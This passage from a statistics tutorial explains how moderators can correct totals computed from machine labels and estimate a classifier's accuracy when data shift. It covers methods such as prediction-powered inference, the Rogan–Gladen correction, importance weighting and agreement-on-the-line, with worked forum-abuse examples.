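Here γ is the margin the classifier is trained to keep between the boundary and the items, ρ is the furthest any item moves in one step, and α is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled items grows. The result requires ρ to be smaller than γ, so that an item that starts outside the margin can't cross the boundary in one step. It also requires the share of each class to stay the same.

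The bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2 at each step, so a loss of 1% could grow to 32% or more over five steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially, so this isn't only a weakness of the proof. Results on the rotated digits were much better, but the moderators should still check the classifier with fresh gold labels along the way.

The method also needs regularisation, which restricts the classifier so that it cannot simply reproduce its old answers. Without it, training on the pseudo-labels need not change the classifier, because they are its own predictions. In a separate experiment on the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. Using probabilities as pseudo-labels, instead of single classes, reduced accuracy to 44.1%.

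A gradual change in the pool is not enough for gradual self-training if the individual items change abruptly. Kumar, Ma and Liang repeated the digit experiment with intermediate sets that contained only upright and steeply rotated digits, raising the share of rotated ones by 5 percentage points at each step. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as training directly on the target. A forum where Portuguese grows from 1% of comments to 20% over a year has a similar problem. The comments as a whole change little from month to month, but no series of small steps leads from an English insult to a Portuguese one. Gradual self-training is more promising for slang that changes a little each month, with new insults appearing alongside old ones that the classifier already detects.

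## How do gold labels correct totals computed from machine labels, and when does shift break the correction?

If the moderators want only a total, such as how many of the million comments are abusive, they can leave the wrong labels in place as long as they know how much the errors change the total. The labeller from the first section flags 116,000 comments when 100,000 are abusive. The moderators can estimate that excess of 16,000 from a held-out gold set without knowing which of the million comments are mislabelled.

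### Prediction-powered inference

Write y for a comment's correct label, with 1 for abusive and 0 for acceptable, and f for its machine label. Since y = f + (y − f), the average of y over the pool is the average machine label plus the average error, y − f. The moderators know every machine label, and they can estimate the average error from n gold comments drawn at random from the N comments in the pool:

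θ̂ = (1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f_i).

The first sum runs over the pool and the second over the gold set. Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023. On the forum's 500 gold comments, the labeller missed 10 abusive comments and wrongly flagged 18 acceptable ones, so the average error is (10 − 18)/500, or −1.6 percentage points. Adding this to the 11.6% of the pool that the labeller flagged gives an estimated abuse rate of 10.0%.

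The gold comments alone would also give 10%, because the labeller flagged the same share of them as of the pool. If it had flagged 13% of the pool, the estimate would be 11.4%, because the formula would correct for a gold sample with slightly too few of the comments that the labeller tends to flag.

If the gold comments and the pool are separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

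With a million comments, the first term is negligible. The labeller is wrong on 5.6% of the gold comments, so Var(y − f) is about 0.056. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is therefore √(0.056/500), or 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.9% to 12.1%. A more accurate labeller or more gold labels would narrow the interval, but a larger pool would not.

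Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each one. In the earlier example of two equally abusive boards, the labeller flagged 13.4% of sports comments and 9.8% of politics comments. Adding the overall average error of −1.6 points to both would leave the false gap of 3.6 points. Gold comments from each board give average errors of −3.4 points for sports and +0.2 for politics, which bring both estimates to 10%.

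### How much weight to give the machine labels

If the labeller is poor, its errors can add more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ on the machine labels. For a simple average, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the estimate as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ_j λf_j + (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − λf_i).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. When the gold set is a random sample of the pool, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because the two terms with λ cancel on average, so λ affects only the precision. With a very large pool, the best value is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. On the forum this is about 0.67, which reduces the standard error from 1.06 to 0.94 points. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one from gold labels alone. A later section covers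 whether the gain is worth having.

Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, show how much such a correction can change a result. They studied whether the tone of news about a company predicts its share returns the next month. Four language models rated the headlines using three prompts each, and the twelve sets of ratings gave estimated effects from 0.083 to 0.226. People then rated about 5% of the data. Their ratings alone gave an estimate of 0.561, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.15. Combining human and machine ratings gave 0.312, with an interval about half as wide, from 0.01 to 0.61.

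The models had rated 75–86% of the headlines correctly, but the noise in their ratings still made the effect look smaller. Duan and Pelger criticise the common practice of reporting how often a labeller agrees with people and then analysing the machine labels without correction. Reporting the agreement does not change the estimate, but the same human labels could have been used to correct it.

The weights mattered in their simulations too. When they weighted three simulated labellers equally and chose the gold items at random, the corrected intervals were about three times as wide as those from gold labels alone. When they tuned the weights and chose which items to label, the intervals were about 30% narrower than those from gold labels alone in two of the three scenarios. In the third, the labellers failed only on unusual items, which a small pilot sample represented poorly, and the nominal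 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% of runs.

### Gold labels chosen by design

Duan and Pelger sent people more of the items on which the models disagreed. This makes the gold set unrepresentative, but a correction can undo that if the researchers know each item's chance of selection. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), replaces each label with

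Ỹ = f + (R/π)(y − f),

where π is the item's chance of getting a human label, and R is 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 100 comments, and the moderators check 1% of flagged comments. On average, 99 of the 100 go unchecked and keep the value 1. The checked one gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99. This value makes no sense as a label for one comment, but the 100 values add up to 0, the true number of abusive comments among them. The moderators can use these values in place of the missing labels in a regression, for example to test whether abuse rises at night. The method makes no assumption about the labeller's errors. If every comment has the same chance of selection, n/N, averaging these values gives the same estimate as prediction-powered inference.

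Egami and colleagues also let researchers use the same gold labels to train the labeller and later correct it. They split the gold set into parts and, for each part, use a labeller trained only on the other parts, a technique called cross-fitting.

*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the two methods as closely related. Both draw on decades of statistical work on missing data, which here are the correct labels of the unread comments. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference belongs to a family of missing-data methods called augmented inverse probability weighting. The most precise methods in that family require a good model of how each item is likely to affect the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses whatever predictions are available, which usually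 makes the estimate somewhat less precise but takes much less work.

Zou and colleagues write the correction in a form that covers many statistics besides averages:

corrected = gold result + ω × (machine result on all items − machine result on gold items),

where ω plays the role of λ. The result could be a regression slope or a classifier's sensitivity. One case where it cannot help is measuring a model's own mean squared error with the same model's predictions. If those predictions stand in for the correct answers, the model's error is zero on every item, so the bracket is always zero.

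### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction comes from medical testing, where a population survey with an imperfect test gives the wrong share of sick people. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let θ be the true share of abusive comments, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The labeller flags a share s of the abusive comments and 1 − c of the acceptable ones, so the share it flags overall is

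p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For the forum, this is (0.116 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.076/0.76, or 10%.

The formula fails when s + c = 1, because the labeller then flags abusive and acceptable comments at the same rate and its labels carry no information about θ. It can also return impossible values. If the forum's labeller flagged only 3% of a new pool, the corrected share would be −1.3%, because a specificity of 96% means it should flag about 4% even when nothing is abusive. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result can mean the assumed error rates do not apply to the new data, but sampling error can also produce one.

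The variance has a term for each quantity that the moderators estimate:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/N + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of abusive and acceptable gold comments. With the forum's 50 and 450, the standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.1 for prediction-powered inference.

When θ is small, errors in the specificity matter most. Edwards and colleagues use the example of a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected share is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 women.

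*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to language models that judge other models' answers. It ranked six chatbots by how often their answers won comparisons, and checked the ranking against people's votes. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw results matched the human ranking in none of 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected results matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered the number of matches from 86 to 46. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, and the noise from estimating its error rates on a tenth of the data outweighed the bias the correction removed. When four tenths of the data served as gold, the correction raised the number of matches from 61 to 75.

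The same idea works for more than two classes. The moderators would estimate from the gold set the share of each true class that receives each machine label, and arrange these shares in a matrix C. The observed class shares equal C times the true ones, so multiplying them by the inverse of C recovers the true shares. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated conference papers with six possible ratings and 200 gold ratings. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the count to 265. The method is unstable when some classes are rare, because a whole column of the matrix is then estimated from a few gold examples.

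### When abuse is rarer in the pool

Both corrections give the forum the right answer when its gold set is a random sample of the pool. Now suppose a labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the moderators' gold set has 250 abusive and 250 acceptable comments, but only 10% of the pool is abusive. This is a label shift, as with the balanced gold set in the first section.

In the gold set, the labeller flags 225 abusive comments and 25 acceptable ones, so its precision is 90%. In the pool it flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18% of comments. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for precision,

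precision = sθ / [sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)],

which here is 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

Prediction-powered inference leaves the 18% estimate unchanged because the labeller's errors cancel out on the gold set, where it missed 25 abusive comments and wrongly flagged 25 acceptable ones. In the pool, however, false alarms affect 9% of comments and misses only 1%, so the estimate is too high. The method's 95% interval, about 15% to 21%, excludes the true share. Giving the machine labels less weight, with λ at 0.8, raises the estimate to 24.4%, further from the truth, because the gold set's 50% share of abusive comments then counts for more.

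The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or exactly 10%. It uses the gold set only to measure sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed.

Now suppose abusers also switch to new insults, so that the sensitivity in the pool falls to 0.6 while the specificity stays at 0.9. The labeller flags 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 15%, of the comments. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.15 − 0.1)/0.8, or 6.25%. The moderators would conclude that abuse was much rarer than it is, and more gold comments from the spring would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

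The methods therefore differ in what they assume is the same in the gold set and the pool. Lee and colleagues compare five ways of estimating a share and set out these assumptions. The last two columns of the table show their formulas applied to the forum, where the true share is 10% in both cases.

| Method | What must hold | Same error rates | Sensitivity falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | Misses and false alarms cancel in the pool | 18% | 15% |
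| Gold labels alone | Same class shares | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Same average error | 18% | 15% |
| Conditional calibration | Same chance of abuse for each machine label | 24.4% | 22% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 10% | 6.25% |

Conditional calibration computes the share of abusive comments separately for flagged and unflagged gold comments, then applies each share to the corresponding part of the pool.

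Lee and colleagues also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of the 1,000 test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers among the 200 gold answers varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased at every share. According to the formulas, when 25% of the gold answers were correct, the estimate from prediction-powered inference was 10 points too low and the one from conditional calibration was 18 points too low.

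This result follows from the simulation's design, which kept the judge's error rates the same in both datasets. It shows what happens under pure label shift, but not how often that occurs in real data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style can affect a judge's error rates, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately. The comparison also covers only the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that the original version of prediction-powered inference can handle label shift when the labels are discrete classes, and they develop a method for continuous labels.

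Which method works can also depend on how the moderators choose the gold comments. Suppose they return to the first labeller, which flags 11.6% of the pool, and label 250 random flagged comments and 250 random unflagged ones. They find 172 abusive comments among the flagged and 6 among the unflagged. Conditional calibration gives 0.116 × 172/250 + 0.884 × 6/250, or about 10%. But the sensitivity and specificity estimated from the raw gold counts are 97% and 76%, and with these the Rogan–Gladen formula returns −17%. Prediction-powered inference returns −3%. These two methods fail here because flagged comments make up half of the gold set but only 11.6% of the pool.

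None of these methods can handle a concept shift, because old gold labels pull every corrected total towards the old rules.

### Importance weighting

Both failed estimates from the sample of flagged and unflagged comments return to about 10% with the weights of stratified sampling, here 464 for a flagged comment and 3,536 for an unflagged one. Importance weighting extends this idea to gold sets that nobody sampled from the pool. It multiplies each gold item by

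w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where q(x) is how common that kind of item is in the pool and p(x) how common it is in the gold set.

Suppose the forum has opened to Portuguese speakers and half the pool is now in Portuguese. The gold set has 950 English comments and 50 Portuguese ones. Each English comment gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each Portuguese one gets 0.50/0.05, or 10.

| | English | Portuguese |
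|---|---|---|
| Gold comments | 950 | 50 |
| Abusive | 95 | 10 |
| Abusive but missed | 19 | 8 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 34 | 0 |
| Average error | −1.6 points | +16 points |

If the labeller behaves the same way in the pool, it flags 11.6% of English comments and 4% of Portuguese ones, or 7.8% overall. Without weights, the average gold error is (27 − 34)/1,000, or −0.7 points, so prediction-powered inference lowers the estimate to 7.1%. With weights, the average error is +7.2 points, which raises the estimate to 15%. This matches abuse rates of 10% in English and 20% in Portuguese.

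The cost is precision, because 50 comments now determine half the answer. A common way to express the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For estimating a simple average, the 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 190 drawn at random from the pool, because the effective sample size is 1,000²/(950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²). The exact loss of precision depends on where the errors are. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the Portuguese comments.

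The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that a comment of a given kind is as likely to be abusive in the pool as in the gold set. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Efficient Inference by Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift* that nobody can test this fully without gold labels from the pool. Without those labels, the moderators can check whether the labeller flags similar comments equally often in both sets, but not whether the flagged comments are abusive as often in the pool as in the gold set.

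Ying and colleagues worked with health records in which doctors had confirmed diabetes for some young patients and an algorithm had labelled all of them. The original version of prediction-powered inference assumed that the user knew how the patients with doctor-confirmed labels differed from the rest. Ying and colleagues instead estimate weights to account for this difference and combine them with a model that predicts the correct label. Their estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges on the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. They also find that machine labels add precision only if they draw on information that the rest of the analysis lacks, such as a doctor's written notes.

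### Three possible totals

When the gold set and the pool differ, the share of problematic comments depends on which comments are counted. Zou and colleagues give the example of a social media company that hand-labels only comments from certain accounts, such as those with many followers. The company might want the share on the whole platform, among the unlabelled comments, or among the labelled ones.

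Each total needs its own weights. Let π(x) be the chance that a comment of kind x gets a human label. Suppose the company labels 10% of comments from popular accounts and 1% of comments from ordinary ones.

| Total wanted | Weight on a gold comment | Popular account | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1/π(x) | 10 | 100 |
| Unlabelled comments | [1 − π(x)]/π(x) | 9 | 99 |
| Labelled comments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

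In their formula above, Zou and colleagues apply these weights to the gold result and to the machine result on gold items. The formula also uses the machine result on all items, including the gold ones, reweighted if the total being estimated requires it. In large samples, the corrected total is at least as precise as one from the weighted gold labels alone. If the company wants to generalise to other comments chosen in the same way, the machine labels can make even the total for labelled comments more precise.

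The guarantee requires that the choice of which comments to label depend only on their recorded features. If a moderator skims the feed and labels whatever looks nasty, the gold comments will be more abusive than others with the same recorded features, and no weight based on those features will correct that. If π(x) is unknown, the company can estimate it, for example with a model that predicts which comments have human labels, but the model must have the right form.

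Zou and colleagues' method performed well in simulations with 50,000 items, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But this was an easy test, because every item had at least a 20% chance of getting a human label, so no weight was above 5, and the simulation used the exact chances. If the forum's moderators labelled 500 comments out of a million, the average weight would be 2,000, and the kinds of comment they rarely labelled would have much larger weights.

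### When the gold set lacks a group

Importance weighting fails when π(x) is zero for some kind of comment. If none of the 1,000 gold comments were in Portuguese, the weight for Portuguese would be 0.50/0, and there would be no gold labels to apply it to. Zou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every kind of item has some chance of getting a label. For label shift, Lee, Ma and Zhao similarly require that every label in the pool also occurs in the gold set. Investment scams would violate this condition if the forum's moderators counted them as a separate class and had no gold examples.

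Software may still produce an estimate if the moderators weight comments by length instead of language, because every weight will be finite. The gold set may even match the pool perfectly on length. But the estimate will then rely on the assumption that the labeller makes the same mistakes on Portuguese comments as on English ones of the same length.

Many small differences can also add up to an error that no weight on recorded features removes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, use a model in which the shift makes many kinds of item randomly more or less common, so that both the inputs and the correct labels for a given input can change. An average from n old items then has a variance of about

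(1/n + δ²) × Var(y),

where δ² measures the strength of the shift. Collecting more old data reduces 1/n but not δ². With δ² = 0.002, 500 old gold labels are worth 250 from the pool, and a million old gold labels are worth no more than 500. Zhang and Rothenhäusler found differences of this kind between the sales records of ten shops. Their model describes many small random changes, though, and a whole new language is one large change.

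If a group has no gold labels, the moderators can only set limits on the overall share of abusive comments. If half the pool is in Portuguese and 10% of the English comments are abusive, the overall share could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the Portuguese comments are abusive, to 55%, if all of them are. If the moderators labelled 50 random Portuguese comments and found 10 abusive ones, the range would shrink to about 11–22%, while labelling another 10,000 English comments instead would hardly change the original range.

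## How can accuracy be checked on changed data with few or no new gold labels?

Before the moderators can decide which new comments to label, they have to notice that the comments have changed. To check this without labelling anything, they mix old gold comments with an equal number of recent pool comments, train a classifier to tell which set each one came from, and test it on comments it has not seen. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, while 80% means the comments have changed.

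This test doesn't show whether the labeller has become less accurate. If the forum's app starts adding "sent from my phone" to every comment, the classifier could separate old comments from new ones perfectly even though the labeller works as well as before. If the forum bans mocking people's appearance, the comments may look the same, but the labeller gets the newly banned ones wrong. The classifier is more useful for choosing which comments to read first, as in Pinterest's search for gaps in its gold set.

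### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods go further and estimate the labeller's accuracy on the pool from old gold labels and unlabelled comments. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. On the forum, where the labeller got 28 of 500 held-out comments wrong, it works like this:

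1. Sort the 500 gold comments by the labeller's confidence.
2. Set a threshold that leaves 28 of them below it, to match the number of mistakes.
3. Find the share of pool comments below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

If 12% of the pool falls below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The 28 comments with the lowest confidence need not be the 28 mistakes, but the estimate relies on the number of comments below the threshold still matching the number of mistakes when the data change.

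Garg and colleagues compared the method with a simpler one, which uses the labeller's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Changed data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Product reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
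| Toxic comments | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object within known classes (four datasets) | 6.6–18.3 | 21.6–29.9 |

Thresholded confidence was clearly better, but on toxic comments, the task most like the forum's, its accuracy estimates were typically off by more than the labeller's error rate of 5.6%.

The method can also miss a problem completely. Suppose again that 40,000 of the million comments contain a new insult, and the labeller confidently marks them all as acceptable. If nothing else has changed, the true error rate rises to 9.4%. The estimate falls slightly, to 5.4%, because the labeller's confidence is above the threshold for all the new comments.

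### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used several neural networks instead of one. Earlier research had found that when many networks face the same shift, plotting their accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old data often gives a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that plotting the rate at which pairs of networks agree in the same way often gives almost the same line. Unlike the accuracy line, the agreement line can be found without new gold labels.

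The moderators would train several networks on the gold set and measure how often each pair agrees on held-out gold comments and on the pool. They would then fit

Φ⁻¹(agreement on pool) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on gold) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, a rescaling that makes the points lie closer to a line. Putting a network's gold accuracy into the same equation gives its estimated accuracy on the pool. For photographs with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues' agreement line had a = 0.87 and b = −0.24. A network with 94.4% accuracy on clear photographs would therefore have an estimated accuracy of 87% on foggy ones. The line through the true accuracies gives 86%.

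The method comes with a partial check, because the moderators can see whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On eight datasets where they did, a refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points. The rates did not lie on a line for the tumour and wildlife-camera tasks, two of the tasks where simple pseudo-labelling did harm, and the errors there were about 5 points. Thresholded confidence, which has no such check, was off by about 12 points on both.

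The two lines match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why. The moderators may not need to train many networks, because saved versions from a single training run also worked, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern among language models pretrained by different organisations and then fine-tuned to answer questions.

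### A critic that disagrees on purpose

An estimate that is right on average can still be too optimistic in a particular case. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) instead seek an upper limit on the error. They start from the identity that the labeller's error on the pool equals its error on the gold set plus the increase, from the gold set to the pool, in how often it disagrees with the correct labels.

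The moderators can't measure that increase, because they don't know the pool's correct labels. They can, however, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the labeller on the gold comments and disagree with it as often as possible on the pool. If the critic's disagreement increases at least as much as that of the correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ,

error on pool ≤ error on gold + (d_pool − d_gold) + √[(n + 4N)·ln(1/δ) / (2nN)],

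where d is the share of comments on which critic and labeller disagree, and n and N are the numbers of gold and pool comments. Suppose the critic disagrees on 2% of gold comments and 15% of the pool. The first two terms give 5.6% + 13%, or 18.6%. With 500 gold comments and δ = 0.05, the last term adds another 11 points, so the moderators could say only that accuracy is at least 70%. With 5,000 gold comments, the last term would be 3.5 points.

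The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the labeller, whereas the correct labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the critic must also be simple, and Rosenfeld and Garg used only linear classifiers built on the labeller's internal features or its raw class scores. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets.

| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Shifts where it did not overestimate accuracy |
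|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

The critic's limits were much more conservative than the estimates, but they were almost never wrong. They were less reliable for networks trained to represent old and new data similarly, because this training removes differences that a critic could use. For those networks, the version using class scores held for only 75% of shifts.

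A critic could detect the forum's new insult if the labeller's internal features set those comments apart. It could label them all abusive, which would add 4 points of disagreement on the pool and none on the gold set. It would miss the new rule against mocking appearance. The gold set has similar comments labelled "acceptable", so the critic can't disagree with the labeller about these comments in the pool without also disagreeing on the gold set.

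### Why no method can always work

Suppose the new word in those 40,000 comments is "teapot", and it is either an insult or an affectionate nickname. The comments and the old gold labels are the same in both cases, so every confidence score, agreement rate and critic's judgement is the same too. But the labeller's error rate is 9.4% if the word is an insult and 5.4% if it is a nickname. Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate of the error rate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

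Garg and colleagues prove this more generally. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if an assumption about the shift also fixes the probability of each label for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. The paper also gives an example in which covariate shift and label shift produce the same inputs but different error rates, so no single method can be right about both.

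Each method therefore depends on an assumption that the unlabelled comments cannot confirm.

| Method | What must hold on the pool |
|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | The share of comments below the old threshold still equals the error rate |
| Agreement between networks | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
| Critic | The correct labels' disagreement with the labeller grows no more than the critic's |
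| Importance weighting | Similar comments have the same chance of being abusive as before, and the gold set includes every kind |

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends importance weighting to cases where past decisions determined who got a label, as when a hospital has diagnoses only for patients whom doctors chose to test. The method multiplies two weights, one for how much more common a kind of patient is in the new hospital than in the original one, and one for how rarely such patients were tested. In experiments with intensive-care records, this tracked the true error better than using either weight alone. The method assumes that similar patients have the same outcomes in both hospitals, and that tested patients resemble untested ones with the same records. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither assumption can be tested directly from the data.

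### Tests on language models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested label-free accuracy estimates on nine open language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct, based on how uncertain the model was about each successive piece of text in the answer. They then averaged these predictions over a set of questions to estimate the model's accuracy on that set.

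When the classifier was trained on one easy and one hard set of mathematics questions, its accuracy estimates for eight other science and mathematics sets were off by an average of 3 to 15 points, depending on the language model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty raised the error to 9 to 19 points, which suggests that a gold set for this purpose should include both easy and hard items. Training on a single set typically gave errors of 20 to 27 points. With both pairs of training sets, the estimates were least accurate for GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. The best versions of thresholded confidence were typically off by 8 or 9 points and did not need the extra classifier.

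Ranking several pools by accuracy is easier than measuring the accuracy of each. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) used language models to predict where a classifier would make mistakes. On the GeoOLID dataset, where the classifier's accuracy varied widely between domains, the predicted and true rankings had an average correlation above 0.62. Rankings were less reliable when the domains' true accuracies were similar.

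Using agreement between repeated answers in place of gold labels can be badly misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which 53 people had language models answer the same hard questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. These models date from 2025, and better ones will make fewer such mistakes, but they can still repeat a wrong answer.

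Different models can also share mistakes, as Kohli's nine did. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies both missed about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Baek and colleagues' method avoids this particular problem because it uses only the change in agreement between old and new data.

### How far a few new labels go

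A small random sample of new gold labels avoids all these assumptions. Suppose a labeller was 90% accurate last spring, and the moderators want to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 80%. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximate formula for the number of labels is

n = [(1.645·√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842·√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

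The moderators could label 70 random comments and flag a drop in accuracy if the labeller gets 12 or more wrong. A labeller that is still 90% accurate would make that many mistakes about 4% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate would do so 77% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop takes many more labels, about 250 for a fall to 85% and about 1,470 for a fall to 88%. The moderators would need more labels still if they estimated the old accuracy from a small gold set, because these figures depend on knowing it exactly.

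The 70 comments can also show what has changed. If 4% of the pool contains "teapot", there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 70 does, and a moderator who reads that comment may know at once whether the word is an insult. A change in the rules will also show up in the new labels, provided that the moderators apply the current rules.

### Choosing which comments to label

In active testing, the moderators choose comments to label that are likely to be informative. Like stratified sampling, the method samples more heavily where the labeller's errors are harder to predict and weights the results to compensate. But each comment can have its own chance of selection, and the moderators can update these chances as results arrive.

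Suppose the labeller is wrong on 40% of 100,000 doubtful comments and on 1% of the other 900,000, for an overall error rate of 4.9%. Estimating that rate from 300 random labels gives a standard error of 1.2 points. If the moderators instead label 106 comments from the doubtful group and 194 from the rest, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, about what 730 random labels would give.

The estimate stays unbiased when the data change, but much of its advantage over a random sample can disappear. If a new insult raises the error rate in the confident group from 1% to 5%, the same 300 labels give a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample. Each mistake found in that group represents about 4,600 others, so finding a few more or fewer changes the estimate a lot.

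### Monitoring over time

Repeating a test every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the moderators ran 52 separate tests in a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have a 93% chance of at least one even if nothing had changed.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a bound that holds at all times at once, so checking it often does not raise the risk of a false alarm. At each step, the method takes a few new gold labels and a larger number of unlabelled items, and a second model labels both sets of items. As in prediction-powered inference, the gold labels correct the error rate implied by the second model's labels, and an adjustable weight sets how much the second model's labels count. The method averages the corrected estimates from the start of monitoring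 and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the true average error exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. If the original error was at most 7% and the moderators tolerate an increase of 3 points, the alarm sounds once they can be confident that the average error is above 10%.

The limit on false alarms holds regardless of how the data change or how good the second model is, as long as the items at each step are drawn at random from the current data. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is fairly lenient. Each step had one gold label and 15 unlabelled items.

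| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with gold labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

A method that used no new gold labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. The second model's labels shortened the delay by 40 steps in one task and 30 in the other, a useful but modest gain. A better second model helped more. On the questions, the alarm came on average at step 509 with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. With a poor second model, the alarm can come later than with gold labels alone, because using the model's labels widens the range of possible estimates and the bound has to allow for this.

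Because the method averages from the start, it is also slow to detect a sudden change after a long stable period. If the labeller's error was 5% for 200 days and then jumped to 15%, the average would take another 200 days to reach 10%. The method is meant to detect lasting deterioration, and moderators who want a faster response could also check a separate sample of 70 comments from time to time.

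*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a test that uses predictions on unlabelled data directly as evidence. The predictions can help even when they are inaccurate. The test works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so reaching $20 is strong evidence against it. But to conclude that abuse has become more common, the moderators would have to assume a pure label shift, with the content of abusive and acceptable comments unchanged. If that assumption is wrong, they could mistake an influx of Portuguese speakers for a rise in abuse.

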